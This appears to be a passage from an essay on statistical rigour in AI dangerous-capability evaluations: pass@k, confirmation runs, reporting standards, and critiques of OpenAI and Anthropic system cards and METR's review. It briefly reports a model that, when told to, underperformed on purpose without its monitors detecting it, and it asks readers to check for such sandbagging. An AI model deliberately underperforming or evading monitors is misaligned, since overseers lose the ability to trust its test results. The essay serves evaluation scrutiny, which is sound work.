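Outside evaluators may have the opposite incentive. A researcher who shows that a well-known model is dangerous will get more attention than one who finds nothing, and can try prompts until the model appears to reach the threshold. The Bonferroni correction guards against this only if the researcher counts every configuration they tried. Developers can also benefit from high scores, since customers pay more for capable models. The same company may therefore report the best of many attempts when it advertises a model's programming ability and a single attempt when it reports on dangerous capabilities.

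### One lucky run

Developers can reasonably object to rules that rely on a single success. Strong safeguards can be expensive and can block legitimate users, and a developer shouldn't have to introduce them because of one fluke. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Under that rule, a model with a true success rate of 1% would pass a task about 10% of the time. With 20 such tasks, at least one would give a false alarm in about 87% of evaluations.

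The evaluator can answer this complaint by fixing a confirmation rule before the first run. For example, one success in ten attempts could trigger 30 fresh runs of the same configuration, with the task counted as passed if the model succeeds at least once more. If the model's true success rate is 1%, and a pass would be a false alarm, this rule reduces the chance of passing from 10% to 2.5%. If the true rate is 10%, and a pass would be correct, the chance falls only from 65% to 62%.

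The fresh runs must use the same model version, prompt, scaffold and budget as the success they are meant to confirm. If the developer has since trained the model to refuse the task, the new runs test the refusal instead of the capability. The developer should also keep the stronger safeguards in place, or delay the release, until the runs are complete. Otherwise it could start a slow confirmation and use the model for weeks without those safeguards.

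Developers can also abuse a confirmation rule if failing the confirmation runs is enough to clear the model. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 30 runs 21% of the time, so 30 failures don't show that a model's rate is below 5%. After 30 failures, the first success no longer triggers the safeguards automatically, but the model still has to pass the below-threshold test, with the first success included in the count, before the developer can clear it.

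Confirming a success with further runs is less useful when one success would be enough to do the harm. If the transcript shows that the success was genuine, even thirty later failures don't change that. A confirmation rule is appropriate when the threshold concerns how reliably the model succeeds, or when the evaluator can't be sure that the first success was genuine.

People who set the limits for such rules have to decide how to divide the risk between the public and the developer. In quality control, the risk of accepting a bad product is called the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk. An ISO/IEC guide (2012) explains how to choose acceptance limits that balance the two. In the five-configuration example, the consumer's risk is at most 5%, while the producer's risk is 91% for a model with success rates of half the threshold. The developer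 can reduce its own risk by paying for more runs, but the public has no similar way to protect itself, which is a good reason to fix the consumer's risk first.

### Testing one version after another

Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and each version needs a new verdict. If ten successive versions are exactly at the threshold and each has a 4.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied this problem for AI data-analysis agents that developers keep updating. An agent's rate of false findings had to stay below a limit in every scenario the researchers simulated.

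Sun and colleagues allow a smaller chance of error for each new version, so that the total never exceeds a fixed amount. The allowance for version r is proportional to 1/r². If the total is 5%, the first version gets about 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. They also test every version on newly simulated data, because a version tested on a fixed set of stored cases could learn to give the right decisions on those cases and the wrong ones everywhere else. In their two experiments, the agents' rates of false findings rose to 9.8% and 18.3% when the developer deployed every update without a check, but stayed at or below 4.5% with the new method.

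In the five-configuration example, the first version would pass only if each configuration had at most four successes in 50 runs. The limit would fall to three for the second version, two for the third and one for the tenth, so later versions would need many more runs to have a reasonable chance of passing.

The ordinary 5% test is enough for a claim about the tenth version alone, even though nine versions came before it. The stricter test is necessary if the developer promises never to release a dangerous version without safeguards, since that promise covers every version. It is also necessary if the developer keeps making small changes to a version that failed and releases the first one that passes, because this is another form of retesting until a pass.

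Capabilities also tend to grow from one version to the next, and correcting for luck doesn't account for that growth. If the previous version succeeded in four of 50 runs and the new one in five, both pass the ordinary test, but the developer has little reason to expect the next version to pass.

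## Reporting the result and reading a developer's report

Developers usually publish their verdicts in a system card, a document that comes out with a model and describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they have to judge the verdicts from what the developer tells them.

Suppose a card lists 8% as a model's best success rate on the hacking task. If the evaluator tried only one configuration, 8% is an unbiased estimate. If it was the best of 50 equally good configurations with 50 runs each, the true rate could easily be 2%, because the best score would then be 8% or more about 59% of the time. If 8% was the chance of success within ten attempts, the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of single attempts.

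### What a report should contain

To let an outsider tell these cases apart, a report should give:

- the exact model version and every configuration the evaluator tried, including those they dropped early
- the number of runs and successes for each task in each configuration
- the budget for each run, and whether scores were still rising when it ran out
- the selector, and whether a real user would have it
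- every run the evaluator excluded, reran or rescored, with the reason
- pass@1 beside pass@k (or the mean beside best-of-k), with the value of k and a measure of uncertainty
- the decision rule, with evidence that the evaluator wrote it before seeing the results

The table shows such an entry for one simulated network attack. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In each of five configurations, the model completes the attack in fewer than 20% of runs |
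| Model version | Release candidate, without safety training |
| Search | 12 combinations of prompt and scaffold on 20 development tasks; the best five went forward, and an appendix lists all 12 scores |
| Runs | 50 per configuration |
| Successes | A: 1, B: 3, C: 0, D: 4, E: 2 |
| Budget | 60 million tokens per run; the slowest success used 35 million |
| Selector | The copied file, which an attacker would also see |
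| Exclusions and disputes | A server fault stopped two runs in B, and the evaluator reran them before seeing any scores; one success in D used a forbidden password file but still counts |
| Best configuration (D) | Pass@1: 8%, upper bound 17%; pass@10: 60%, upper bound 85% |
| Rule fixed in advance | Make the claim only if no configuration succeeds more than five times |
| Verdict | Below the threshold in these five configurations |

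This entry gives readers enough data to check whether D's lead could be luck. The five configurations succeeded 10 times in 250 runs, or 4% of the time. If each had a true success rate of 4%, about 53% of such tests would have at least one configuration succeed four or more times, so D's lead may be luck. The verdict is the same either way, because even the upper bound on D's success rate is below 20%.

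The entry also shows how little the verdict would reassure someone who faces a persistent attacker. With ten attempts, the attacker would probably succeed.

### How developers report repeated attempts

According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of seven developers, OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking, often pass@1 for self-improvement, and consensus@32 (a majority vote among 32 answers) for multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic reported pass@30 for hacking and pass@5 for some long virology tasks. The comparison lists no such methods for Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests at all for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

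Pass@12 is a suitable measure for an attacker who works on their own computer, though such a person could often make far more than 12 attempts. To claim that a model is below the threshold, OpenAI would need to use a larger k or an upper bound that accounts for more attempts.

Consensus@32 is a reasonable choice for a novice without an answer key, but it may understate what a trained biologist could get.

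OpenAI's use of pass@1 for self-improvement is harder to defend, since AI researchers can often keep the best attempt. Pass@1 would suit a claim about whether the model can work through a long series of tasks without anyone checking the results.

Anthropic's pass@5, by contrast, probably overstates what a novice without a selector would get. An overestimate is acceptable when a developer argues that a model is safe, but it weakens an argument that the model is dangerous.

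OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for hacking, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound can establish the first two ratings but not the third, because the model may be more capable than the tests showed.

For hacking, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks in which the model must work out how a program behaves without its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's scores as 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.2% must be the share of tasks that Astra solved at least once. OpenAI defines the pass@4 score as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which could also mean the best of four complete passes through the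 benchmark. But the score for a complete pass typically varies by only about 2 points by chance, so the best of four could hardly be 11 points above the average.

ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each of 41 known flaws in a browser component and credits every attack stage reached in any attempt. Because stages from different attempts are combined, the total can be higher than the score of the best single attempt. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed with the intended flaw, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. For flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, noze lists its score as 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for Sol.

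OpenAI had stronger evidence than either benchmark provided. Without expert hints, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. The number of other targets OpenAI tried first matters little for a claim that the model is above the threshold.

Astra's biology score depends heavily on how refusals are counted. On a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. It refused or avoided 16 others, which OpenAI counts as successes, raising the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, which would give a score of 86%. OpenAI publishes both the raw and adjusted scores, so readers can see that the model passes the threshold only after an adjustment.

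OpenAI gives much less support for its self-improvement verdict. Astra scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which corresponds to 32 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but its text gives neither the threshold nor the number of attempts per bug. If Astra tried each bug once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, and an outsider can't tell whether the threshold falls within that range.

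OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests. The finding is still a reason to base a below-threshold verdict on more than low scores.

OpenAI uses a better format for the card's jailbreak results, plotting how often the model withstands all n attacks as n grows. A similar curve for dangerous capabilities would let readers choose the number of attempts that fits the attacker they have in mind.

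Anthropic relies more on comparisons between models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it generally tests several versions during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it, so the verdict depends less on one lucky or unlucky version. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology and chemistry tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, citing other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. It had also described Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as no advance on its more capable models.

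If one model is below a threshold and another is no more capable, the second is below it too. This inference avoids expensive tests, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second. Similar scores are also weak evidence of similar ability when the tests are small. If two models each score 15% on 100 separate questions, the newer one could still be about 10 points better.

Most other developers have disclosed less. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found tests of AI research ability only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons but gave no details of the method. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no hacking tests.

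### What standards and policies require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. A report can earn minimum or full credit on each requirement. To earn minimum credit, a developer must name the model version, describe the prompts, tools and scaffold, disclose sampling methods such as best-of-n, and give suitable summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty. Full credit requires further details, including the budget, the number of runs and the reason for choosing those statistics.

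STREAM also asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test and leaves readers to judge the test itself, so a developer could get full credit for honestly describing a weak search. It sets no minimum number of attempts, and it allows developers to report the maximum score without the mean if they justify the choice.

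One of its invented examples needs more detail. A model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run reaches 68.8%. The best of ten such runs would typically score about 60%, and would reach 68.8% or more by chance only about 4% of the time. The example attributes the high score to a slightly different prompt, but that makes the run a separate configuration, and one run can't show how good the new prompt is. The evaluator should list that configuration separately and run it again.

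In another example, the evaluator generates five answers to each question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and makes up to three more attempts at questions with low scores. The number of attempts varies between questions, and a user without the answer key couldn't select answers this way. The extra attempts and the selection can only raise the score, so they don't weaken a claim that the model is below a threshold, but the evaluator shouldn't call the result best-of-5.

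Company policies are less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models, every three to six months. The report must include evaluation results and Anthropic's reasoning, but these requirements don't mention the number of attempts, which Anthropic's 2023 policy had set at ten. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This is understandable, since tests quickly become too easy for new models, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check that Anthropic chose its decision rule before seeing the results.

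OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for its new tests of Critical biological capability, such as 0.60 for predicting how mutations affect a protein. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and expects to change them, so a reader comparing successive system cards should check whether a model's score changed or the threshold did.

McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability tests as a key component of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic explains how it complies with the Code in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its scaling policy alone does not fully describe its obligations to European regulators. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend AISI's advice on elicitation to avoid basic faults in a test.

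In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), follow one of STREAM's requirements by plotting each model's success rate on ExploitBench with a 95% confidence interval. Before comparing those rates with Astra's 100%, a reader would have to check that both tests combine attempts in the same way.

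### Outside reviews

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman mainly complains that developers publish results without explaining why they indicate safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI said only that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests of dangerous scientific knowledge without comparing them with human performance. For one set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than its predecessor, which had already passed two of them.

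A commenter on the essay defended high thresholds because current tests don't require the long memory and continual learning that real work does. This may justify a high threshold, but the developer still has to state it. The Astra card states a numerical threshold for each biology test, which answers part of the criticism, but the criticism still applies to the card's self-improvement section.

METR examined a single claim in more depth. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the models, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

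METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people still chose the direction.

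Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue.

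Contacting only the employees whose answers suggested danger is similar to rerunning only a model's successes, because both can only lower the count. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's report had shown this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

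Anthropic had the right to veto the review but allowed publication without removing anything. METR wants future agreements to let a developer remove only sensitive information. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review only when a Risk Report both covers a model past the company's AI research threshold and leaves important information out of the public version. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. In a commentary on the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) notes that the Trust had not requested a review and urges it to do so next time.

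### Questions for a reader

A reader can reject a below-threshold claim as unproven without concluding that the model is dangerous. The first four questions matter most because a report that leaves any of them unanswered hasn't established its claim.

1. Which model version, harm and attacker does the claim cover? Tests with safeguards switched on say little about someone who gets around them or steals the model.
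2. How many attempts could that attacker make, and does the reported k match?
3. Which configurations did the evaluator try, and would a competent attacker try an obvious one that is missing?
4. Does the developer give an upper bound below the threshold, or only a score below it?
5. Were scores still rising when the budget or the time for elicitation ran out?
6. Could a real user pick out the successful attempt? If so, an average alone is too reassuring.
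7. Did the evaluator examine failures as carefully as successes, and would the verdict survive if every disputed run counted as a success?
8. Did the developer set the threshold and the decision rule before seeing the scores?
9. If the claim relies on a comparison with an older model, what evidence cleared that model, and how large a difference could the comparison have missed?
10. What evidence is there that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose?
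11. Has anyone independent seen the unpublished evidence, and could the developer have stopped them from publishing their view?
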